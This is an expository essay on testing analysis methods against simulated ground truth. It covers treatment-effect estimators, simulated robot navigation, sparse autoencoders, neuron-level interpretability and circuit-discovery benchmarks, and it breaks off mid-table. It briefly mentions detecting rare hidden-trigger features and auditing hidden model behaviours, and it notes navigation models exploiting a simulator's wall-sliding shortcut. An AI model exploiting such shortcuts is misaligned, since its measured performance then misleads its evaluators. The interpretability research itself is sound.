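An experiment can measure a treatment's average effect, but many newer methods estimate a separate effect for each person. Nobody can observe these individual effects, because each person either receives the treatment or doesn't. Researchers who develop such methods therefore mostly use semi-simulated data, in which each person's outcomes with and without the treatment are generated by a formula. Companies that apply the methods have to use measures they can compute from real data.

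| Measure | What it shows | Possible with real data? |
|---|---|---|
| Error in individual effects | How far each predicted effect is from the true one | No |
| Uplift in the top 20% | The effect among the people whom the method expects to benefit most | Yes |
| Qini score | The gain from treating people in the method's order instead of at random | Yes |
| Factual loss | The error in predicting the outcomes that occurred | Yes |

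Uplift can be measured just by comparing groups when a company assigns a treatment at random. If 6% of the treated people and 4% of the untreated people in the fifth that a method ranks highest buy a product, the uplift is 2 percentage points. But a method that doubled every predicted effect would rank people in the same order and get the same uplift, even though its individual predictions were badly wrong.

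Panagopoulos (2026), in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, compared 19 methods on 112 semi-simulated and 5 real datasets. The first check was whether different measures rank the methods similarly on the same semi-simulated data. The method with the smallest error in individual effects ranked 13th on average for uplift and about 12th for the Qini score, while a method chosen at random would rank 10th on average. These averages are imprecise because the datasets come from only three families, one of which supplies 100 of the 112.

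Panagopoulos then compared the rankings on the two kinds of data, using only measures that can be computed on real data, and found that they differed considerably. Of the general strategies for estimating effects, the X-learner and a neural network called DragonNet had the best average ranks on semi-simulated data, while the DR-learner and R-learner had the best on real data. He concludes that rankings on semi-simulated data do not transfer reliably to real data.

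To support this conclusion, he would need to compare the real datasets with each other, which he doesn't do. The best method also varied among them. On a medical dataset, one method ranked first by uplift, by the Qini score and by a third ranking measure, but it ranked first by none of these on the two marketing datasets or the retail one. If results differ this much between real datasets, then some of the difference between real and semi-simulated results isn't due to simulation.

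A matched pair of datasets comes closer to isolating the effect of simulation. Both contain the same 14 million records from the advertising company Criteo, with the same background variables and treatments, but one has real outcomes and the other has simulated ones. The ranking of six methods carried over in part. The method that came first on the simulated outcomes tied for second on the real ones, and one that had tied for second came first. But Panagopoulos scored the simulated version with measures that require each record's outcomes both with and without treatment, and the real version with measures that don't. This change of measure could account for some of the difference in ranking. Scoring the simulated version with the real-data measures as well would help check this.

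### A simulator that came to predict real performance

Robotics researchers can run the same program in a simulator and on a real robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* to test Habitat, a simulator for training models to navigate buildings. They scanned a laboratory room with three layouts of cardboard obstacles and built a virtual copy of each. Nine navigation models then attempted the same routes in the real room and its virtual copies, for a total of 810 runs. The real-world half took about 40 hours.

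With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. A second score, which gives more credit for shorter routes, had a correlation of 0.60.

Much of the gap arose because simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, instead of stopping. The models had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts, much as causal discovery algorithms can exploit varsortability. The real robot stops when it touches something, so the shortcuts failed. Kadian and colleagues switched off the sliding and tried 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlations to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score. The simulator then put five of the 36 pairs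 of models in the wrong order by route score, down from nine.

The simulated route scores also came closer in size to the real ones. Based on the published averages for each model, the typical gap fell from 0.14 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same nine models in the same room. They suspect that zero random error worked best only because their model of the error was unrealistic, since real robots never move perfectly. The change to the sliding is more convincing because they knew how the sliding misled the models and that the real robot behaves differently.

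### How to run the check

This comparison requires several methods, some real cases and a trustworthy way to score the methods on those cases. For alignment methods, scoring is usually the hardest part. The correct answers might come from an experiment, as with the work programme; from cases that should contain nothing to find, like the resting scans; or from people, as when researchers compare simulated annotators with human ones. The researcher then runs every method in both settings, scores it the same way, and compares the ranks and sizes of the scores. The sizes matter because if a simulator added 0.3 to every method's score, the simulated and real scores would correlate perfectly even though every simulated score was 0.3 too high.

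The correlation also needs an interval. The usual calculation transforms the correlation r, measured over n methods, into a quantity z whose standard error depends only on n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 over 10 methods:

1. z = ½ ln(1.8 / 0.2) = 1.10, and its standard error is 1/√7 = 0.38.
2. The 95% interval for z is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.38, or about 0.36 to 1.84.
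3. Reversing the transformation gives an interval for the correlation of about 0.34 to 0.95.

Ten methods are too few to distinguish a simulator with a correlation of 0.34, which would be a poor guide to which method is best, from one with 0.95, which would be excellent. With 30 methods and the same observed correlation, the interval would be 0.62 to 0.90. For the success rates of the nine navigation models, the interval is −0.55 to 0.75 before the adjustment and 0.41 to 0.97 after it. Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the methods are independent draws from some population, but the nine models share one design. The second interval also doesn't account for the search for the best setting.

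The n in the formula is the number of methods, not the number of runs. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a newer robot benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success at picking up objects, using 752 real attempts. More attempts would make each control program's score more precise, but finding out whether the simulator predicts the performance of other programs would require testing more of them.

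The choice of methods can also inflate the correlation. Take five methods with these scores:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Real | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Across the five working methods, the correlation between simulated and real scores is exactly 0. Adding a broken method that scores 0 in both settings raises the correlation to 0.99, although the simulator is no more useful for choosing among the original five. The comparison should therefore include only methods that someone might seriously choose between.

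Noise in the real scores, by contrast, lowers their correlation with the simulated scores. If only 64% of the variation in the real scores reflects true differences between methods and the rest is chance, even a perfect simulator would have an expected correlation of about √0.64 = 0.8. Researchers can estimate how much of a shortfall is due to noise by splitting the real runs in half and correlating the scores from the two halves. Correlating scores from two different sets of real cases shows how well a ranking of methods carries over from one real set to another. The study of treatment-effect methods did not include this comparison.

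If the check fails, the researcher can look for the cause and change the simulation, as Kadian and colleagues did. They should then test the new version on methods and real cases that were not used in the adjustment. With nine models, one could use six to choose the settings and reserve three for the test. Three are too few for a useful correlation, so it would be more informative to predict each reserved model's real score before running it and report the prediction errors.

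## Testing sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they can't directly check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found them. Instead, they test SAEs on synthetic activations built from features they chose, and use indirect measures on real activations. Work from 2026 shows problems with both methods.

### Superposition and how an SAE works

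Many neurons (the individual units of a network's layers) respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Such neurons seemed unsuitable for the simplest way of studying a network, which is one neuron at a time.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network that needs more features than it has dimensions can give each feature its own direction in the space of activations and let the directions overlap. This works well as long as few features are active at once. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate the problem with three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. To read a feature's strength, we project the activation onto its direction and replace negative values with zero:

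| True strengths | Projections | Final readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.7, −0.35, −0.35 | 0.7, 0, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature fires alone, but two of them drop to zero when all three fire. A better method of reading the features would not help much, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore produce exactly the same activation as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and a method that favors explanations with fewer features will choose the first set even when the second is correct.

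An SAE has to learn the directions as well as read the strengths. Its encoder turns an activation a into a long list f of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder adds up one learned direction for each active latent to produce a reconstruction â:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)
â = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are matrices, the b's are constants, and σ sets negative or small values to zero. In the classic version, training minimises

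loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on active latents, with λ setting the balance. The true features appear in neither term, so an SAE can achieve a low loss without finding them. Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways:

| Design | How it keeps f sparse |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k largest latents for each activation |
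| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a batch, so the number varies between activations |
| JumpReLU | Keeps latents that exceed a learned threshold |
| Matryoshka | Also makes the first few latents reconstruct the activation alone, which encourages them to represent common, general concepts |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the remaining error |

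This field began using synthetic data with the toy models of 2022. Cui and colleagues recount that Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with sparse features. Single neurons came to respond to several features, and the features' directions formed regular shapes such as polygons. The experiments showed that superposition can arise, but not how common it is in language models. Many later toy experiments used fewer than ten features.

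### High explained variance without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built a more crowded test. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with each feature firing independently. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the synthetic data.

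They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. They also counted how many true features matched a learned direction, with a match defined as a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| | Features recovered, equal firing rates | Features recovered, long-tailed rates |
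|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance. With long-tailed rates, all four designs explained about 71%.

Such scores are possible because there are 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. The best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given activation, so using that direction removes about 0.35², or 12%, of the squared error. Picking 20 directions this way, one after another, can explain most of the variance even if none of them is a true direction. An SAE picks all its latents at once, which is less efficient, but it can also adjust its directions during training.

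The long-tailed result has an additional explanation. The most common features fired about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 316,000, with the logarithms of the rates spread evenly between these limits. The most common fraction q of the features then accounts for this share of all firings:

share of firings ≈ 1 − 10^(−4.3q)

Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. By this formula, the top 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, and the top 43% produce almost 99%. A recovery rate of 43% is therefore much better than it looks for describing typical activity, but poor for finding a rare feature, such as one that responds only to a hidden trigger.

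One example is enough to prove that high explained variance does not guarantee recovery. Korznikov and colleagues also argue that a more realistic setting would be harder, because theirs leaves out the correlations between real features. That argument works only if their synthetic test is easier than the realistic setting in every respect that matters, but the crowding makes the synthetic test harder.

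We can estimate how much harder by assuming that every active feature has strength 1 and that the encoder has all the true directions. The other active features add random interference to each reading, with a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45. A threshold of 1 would catch about half of the 20 active features and let through about 40 of the 3,180 inactive ones. In SynthSAEBench, the larger benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the interference is only about √(34/768) = 0.21, and the same threshold would exclude nearly every inactive feature.

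Language models have thousands of dimensions, so their features should overlap even less if they point in random directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even with ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour would have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The same calculation gives about 0.37 for the 3,200-feature test. The near-total failure of three designs in that test is therefore weak evidence that they also fail on language models.

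### Opposite rankings on the same benchmark

SynthSAEBench adds structure that the smaller test lacks. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 form trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if its parent, "dog", fires. Features with the same parent never fire together. The benchmark also includes weaker correlations between features and long-tailed firing rates. Its recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because researchers assume that language models also have more features than any SAE has latents.

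Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but recovered features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly to each other and fell between the two. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, which did best in the smaller test, where Matryoshka was among the designs that failed.

Differences in the data may explain the results. Matryoshka training rewards an SAE for learning general concepts before specific ones, which suits data in which general features fire more often and specific ones depend on them. The 3,200-feature test has no general features to learn, so the extra requirement may only hinder learning. Similarly, TopK's fixed limit suits data in which roughly the same number of features is active each time.

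But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and the order did not reverse. The scores below are average cosine similarities between true and learned features, calculated by pairing each feature with its closest match.

| Design | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

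Matryoshka came first in one study and last in the other on the same benchmark. Differences in the data can't explain this, so the studies must have differed in training, scoring, or both.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the JumpReLU settings for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka SAEs a new auxiliary loss, a training term that revives latents that have stopped firing. They report that the new loss improved Matryoshka most when few latents were active. Unused latents could therefore explain its low score at 20 active latents in the other study, but they are a less likely explanation at 100. The two studies also use different scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match latents to features one to one, while the other score lets several features share a match.

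A factorial experiment would separate these explanations by training SAEs on each dataset with each training recipe and applying both scores to every SAE. It should also include a version of SynthSAEBench without the trees, since the published variations deepen the trees but don't remove them. Until someone runs this experiment, neither ranking is a good reason to choose an SAE design for a language model.

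### Known patterns and new predictions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench do transfer to language models, because it reproduces five patterns that researchers have seen there:

- Matryoshka SAEs score well on measures of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on those measures.
- SAE latents detect concepts less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. On SynthSAEBench, the best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88 and the classifiers 0.97.
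- Allowing more active latents finds more of a feature's true firings but adds more false ones.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

The paper cites work from 2024 or 2025, some of it by Chanin, for each of the five patterns. The patterns were therefore known when the benchmark appeared, and reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting them would have been. The designers of a synthetic benchmark have to choose the number of features, their overlap, the correlations and the trees, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for a language model. With so many choices, a designer could unintentionally choose settings that give familiar results.

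The patterns also differ in how informative they are. We would expect a classifier with labels to beat a method without them on almost any data, and loosening a detector nearly always produces more hits and more false alarms. The Matryoshka result is less predictable, but it is also the one that the other group could not reproduce in its rerun.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results provide some evidence against accidental tuning. When they varied the correlations, firing rates, firing strengths and tree depth, Matryoshka generally stayed ahead on quality and Matching Pursuit stayed ahead on reconstruction. In one exception, SAEs with the classic penalty had the most accurate directions when firing strengths varied a lot.

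Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report a new finding from the benchmark: as they reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. This fits the calculation for random directions, since picking latents one after another exploits a crowded space efficiently. Others can test this finding, and the new auxiliary loss for Matryoshka SAEs, on language models. A more convincing test of transfer would be to publish the benchmark's ranking of several new designs before anyone trains them on a language model.

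### An audit of the scores for real activations

That test would need reliable scores for real activations. The standard collection is SAEBench, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines six of its measures. Three of them show the range of results:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier to detect a concept from only a few latents.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It switches off the N latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.
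- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the N latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession. The score is high if this harms recognition of that class and leaves the others intact.

Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. He then scored SAEs at many points during their training on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, because a good measure should rise as training proceeds. Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared synthetic versions of the measures with how well each SAE had recovered the true directions. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

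| Measure | Variation between seeds, as a share of the score | Trend during training | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | Rises | +0.49 to +0.87, with 16 latents |
| TPP | 3–39% | Rises for N up to 10, falls for N of 50 or more | −0.03 at N = 10 |
| SCR | 3–7% | Falls in two of four SAEs at N = 10, and in all four for N of 50 or more | +0.65 at N = 10, −0.64 at N = 500 |

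Seed noise limits what a single comparison can show. Let s be the standard deviation between seeds, estimated from five runs. Two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. This threshold is about 0.09 for SCR at N = 500 and 0.008 for a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

Retraining adds further noise. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. On several measures, including SCR and TPP at some settings, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked the best one largely by chance.

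SCR also scored an artificial SAE built from the true features lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This evidence depends on SynthSAEBench being realistic in the relevant respects, but the falling scores during training come from a real model. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a strong case against SCR and TPP with many latents switched off. With only 10 switched off (N = 10), the synthetic results for SCR are more favourable, although its score still fell for half of the real SAEs.

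Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation at N = 10 depends on details of the synthetic model. It was +0.90 when firing strengths varied 2.5 times as much, and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. He concludes that random variation in the tasks can't explain the difference, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. The approximate formula for correlations used earlier gives z = 1.47 and z = −0.10, each with a standard error of 1/√(5 − 3) = 0.71. The difference is 1.57 with a standard error of 1.0, so it could be due to chance in which five SAEs he trained. The experiment is worth repeating with more SAEs, but the results from the 35 SAEs are much better evidence that SCR can mislead.

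### Random baselines on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues checked the scores differently, by training SAEs on real activations while keeping part of each SAE fixed at random values. This should prevent the SAEs from learning proper features. If they still score as well as normal SAEs, a high score is not evidence that an SAE has found true features.

One version keeps the decoder's directions random, and a second keeps the encoder random. In a third, called the "soft-frozen" decoder, training can adjust each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents.

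| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe what activates each latent, then tested whether the description predicted new activations. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 on this test and soft-frozen ones 0.88.

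The paper's summary overstates the results when it says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. It compares the trained SAEs with the best baseline for each score, using the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every score. Across three model layers, two SAE designs and five baseline variants, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

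The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to almost any other direction the SAE needs, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but it can still get much closer to that feature than a random direction would.

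Chanin's audit explains some of the other high scores. When he shuffled the decoder's directions in a finished SAE, its scores for sparse probing and for descriptions hardly changed, because both measures depend only on the encoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a normally trained encoder, so its good scores on these measures are unsurprising. Freezing the encoder is a more relevant test. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

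Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights and the usual number of active latents. It scored 0.74 on sparse probing and 0.29 on a causal editing measure, while the trained SAE scored 0.86 and 0.70. Training therefore improves both scores, but reporting the random baseline beside every score, as Korznikov and colleagues recommend, would keep readers from mistaking 0.74 for a good probing score.

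Korznikov and colleagues also argue that TopK's success on synthetic data is an artefact of the simple setup, because their frozen TopK baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained TopK SAEs on real activations. This doesn't follow, since they had just argued that these scores cannot show whether an SAE has found true features. If they are right, similar scores cannot show that TopK failed to find them. It remains unknown whether TopK's advantage on synthetic data carries over to real activations.

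There is better evidence that SAEs trained on real models can also reconstruct activations well without finding the true features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data from three language models with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens (short pieces of text). With only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the reference SAEs. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features closely matched one in the reference SAE, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. A match doesn't prove that a feature is real, because the reference is also an SAE. Still, two SAEs with such different features can't both have found the true set, even though both reconstruct the activations well.

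### Whether neurons are already the features

Both synthetic tests are based on the same assumption as SAEs, that activations are sparse sums of overlapping directions. This assumption is one reason researchers train SAEs instead of studying neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the choice of SAEs over neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he describes as an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

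Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence from InceptionV1, including the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He attributes the network's confusing last layer to problems with its architecture and to weak interpretability tools. With later improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In language models, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

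Other work from 2026 has broadly similar findings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported in January that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

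In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than saying each neuron has one meaning. For example, one neuron promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, contexts that have nothing else in common.

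In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), questions how far the sparsity result extends. Tigges and colleagues had measured it in one model, where keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing the same increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. An explanation that involves so many neurons may be hard to understand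 even if each neuron is easy to understand.

These findings are compatible with the idea that activations are sums of directions. In a language model, each of these neurons adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. The neurons of all layers together far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so their vectors must overlap. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, as both groups did with Gemma-2-2B. Clean neurons can therefore coexist with superposition in the activations those SAEs are trained on. But the findings do weaken the argument that researchers need an SAE to get interpretable units.

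The findings also don't settle whether real features are single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that some concepts may instead lie on curved surfaces. They suggest building synthetic models on competing assumptions and checking which model makes SAEs train as they do on language models.

Neurons could also improve the synthetic tests. A layer's neurons contribute exactly the sum of their activations times their output vectors, so researchers know one correct breakdown even in a real model. They could record which neurons fire on real text, keep only the strongest ones, add up their vectors and test whether an SAE recovers them. This semi-synthetic test would replace random directions and invented correlations with real ones while keeping the truth known. If an SAE failed to recover the neurons from the full sum, the result would be ambiguous, since its features might describe the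 sum better than the neurons do. Keeping only the strongest neurons would at least ensure that a sparse answer exists.

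## Testing circuit discovery on networks with known circuits

After finding a model's features or neurons, researchers still need to learn how these work together. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs process each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with these components as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads what another wrote. The circuit for a behaviour is a subset of nodes and edges that produces it, and circuit discovery is the search for that subset. One much-studied behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence such as "Ann and Tom came in, and Tom gave a key to" with "Ann".

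### Activation patching on three nodes

Most discovery methods build on activation patching, which gives a component the activation it would have on a different input. Take a network that adds up three nodes, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. B and C cancel, so the output is 3x + 2. Patching takes three runs, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call clean, corrupt and patch:

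1. In the clean run, x = 1. The nodes are 5, 1 and −1, and the output is 5.
2. In the corrupt run, x = 4. The nodes are 14, 4 and −4, and the output is 14.
3. In the patch run, x = 1 again, but the researcher gives one or more nodes their values from the corrupt run.

| Patched nodes | Output | Change from clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | +9 |
| B | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | +3 |
| C | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 | −3 |
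| B and C | 5 + 4 − 4 = 5 | 0 |

Patching in this direction tests whether a node is necessary. To test whether a node is sufficient, the researcher starts from the corrupt run and restores the node's clean value. Restoring A alone gives 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, the full clean answer, so A is a circuit by itself. A method that patches one node at a time would wrongly add B and C. It can also miss two nodes that back each other up, because patching either one alone does not change the output.

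Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when they replace everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m measures the behaviour, for instance how strongly the model favours the right name. "Empty" means the model with every component replaced. If m is the output of the three-node network, A alone scores (5 − 14)/(5 − 14) = 1 and B alone scores (11 − 14)/(5 − 14) = 1/3.

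Patching every edge of a large model separately takes too long, so researchers use shortcuts:

| Method | How it chooses edges or nodes |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Goes through the graph and removes edges whose patching has little effect |
| EAP | Estimates the effect of patching every edge at once, from gradients |
| EAP-IG | Does the same, but averages gradients at several steps between the two inputs |
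| Subnetwork probing (SP) | Trains a mask to keep few parts while preserving the behaviour |

A gradient is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change. EAP multiplies this rate by the full size of the replacement, which is accurate only if the output changes at a constant rate. If the output is flat near the clean value but rises further away, EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG can detect the rise because it also samples gradients at points between the clean value and its replacement.

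### Compiling a program into a transformer

To check whether these methods find the right circuit, researchers need a network whose circuit they know. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, made such networks by compiling programs directly into transformer weights. In one example, the program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it first marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

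1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Turn each operation into a model block. Operations on single positions become MLPs, and operations that combine positions become attention heads.
4. Assign the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write the weights.

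In the compiled network, one MLP marks the x's and one attention head averages the marks. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two computed variables.

Trained networks look very different from compiled ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and that no features share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The example program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. But when they compressed a program that sorts numbers, accuracy stayed nearly perfect while the layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compressed network seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of a separate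 dimension for each possible position. Compression had made the network more realistic, but its designers no longer knew exactly how it worked. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which trains an ordinary network to follow a known program. The researcher assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network, then draws two inputs, a base and a source. The program and the network both run on the base input, but one variable and its assigned component take the values they would have on the source input. The loss is low when the two outputs agree.

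Suppose we want node A in the three-node network to do the whole calculation. With base 1 and source 4, the program and the network both output 14. They also agree for every other pair of inputs, so the loss is zero, even though patching B or C alone changes the output. The training never swaps the activations of nodes outside the intended circuit, so it doesn't penalize those nodes for affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues describe this problem using a similar example.

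Their strict version adds a term that swaps those nodes too and requires the output to remain the correct answer for the base input. Patching B gives 8 instead of 5, so the network incurs a penalty. The full loss is a weighted sum:

loss = interchange loss + w × strictness loss + ordinary error with no swap

Gupta and colleagues set w between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task, and trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Many nodes outside the circuit affected the output in models trained without the strictness term, but hardly any did in models trained with it.

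This control covers only inputs from the task, and nodes outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, which removes such constants, some of these nodes did affect the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but add that researchers widely consider this method unreliable.

### Realism and the ranking in 2024

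Gupta and colleagues tested how realistic InterpBench's strictly trained networks are by training ordinary transformers on the same tasks. For 11 tasks, they ran ACDC at various thresholds on the compiled, strictly trained and ordinary versions, and measured how accurate each remained without the nodes that ACDC rejected. The strictly trained networks matched the ordinary ones more closely than the compiled networks did. They also plotted the weights for one task, and the strictly trained network's distribution was much closer to the ordinary network's than the compiled network's was. These checks compare InterpBench with small networks trained on toy tasks, so they don't show that it resembles a language model.

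Gupta and colleagues then ranked the discovery methods by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random true edge above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ACDC did best on the 16 main models, and EAP-IG and an edge-based version of SP were close behind. Plain EAP did poorly. ACDC clearly beat the original SP (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on circuits identified by people had found them about equally good. They found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG and concluded that the two were equally good on these tasks, but 16 models are too few to establish that.

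The ranking may partly be an artefact of the test networks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Small gradients would put EAP and SP at a disadvantage they might not have on a language model.

### The same methods on built and natural networks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) by Mueller and colleagues includes one network built to perform IOI and four pretrained language models. Nobody knows which edges belong to the true circuits in the pretrained models, so the benchmark scores the circuits found there by how far their faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, with 0 as a perfect score. The table shows results for IOI.

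| Method | Built network, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
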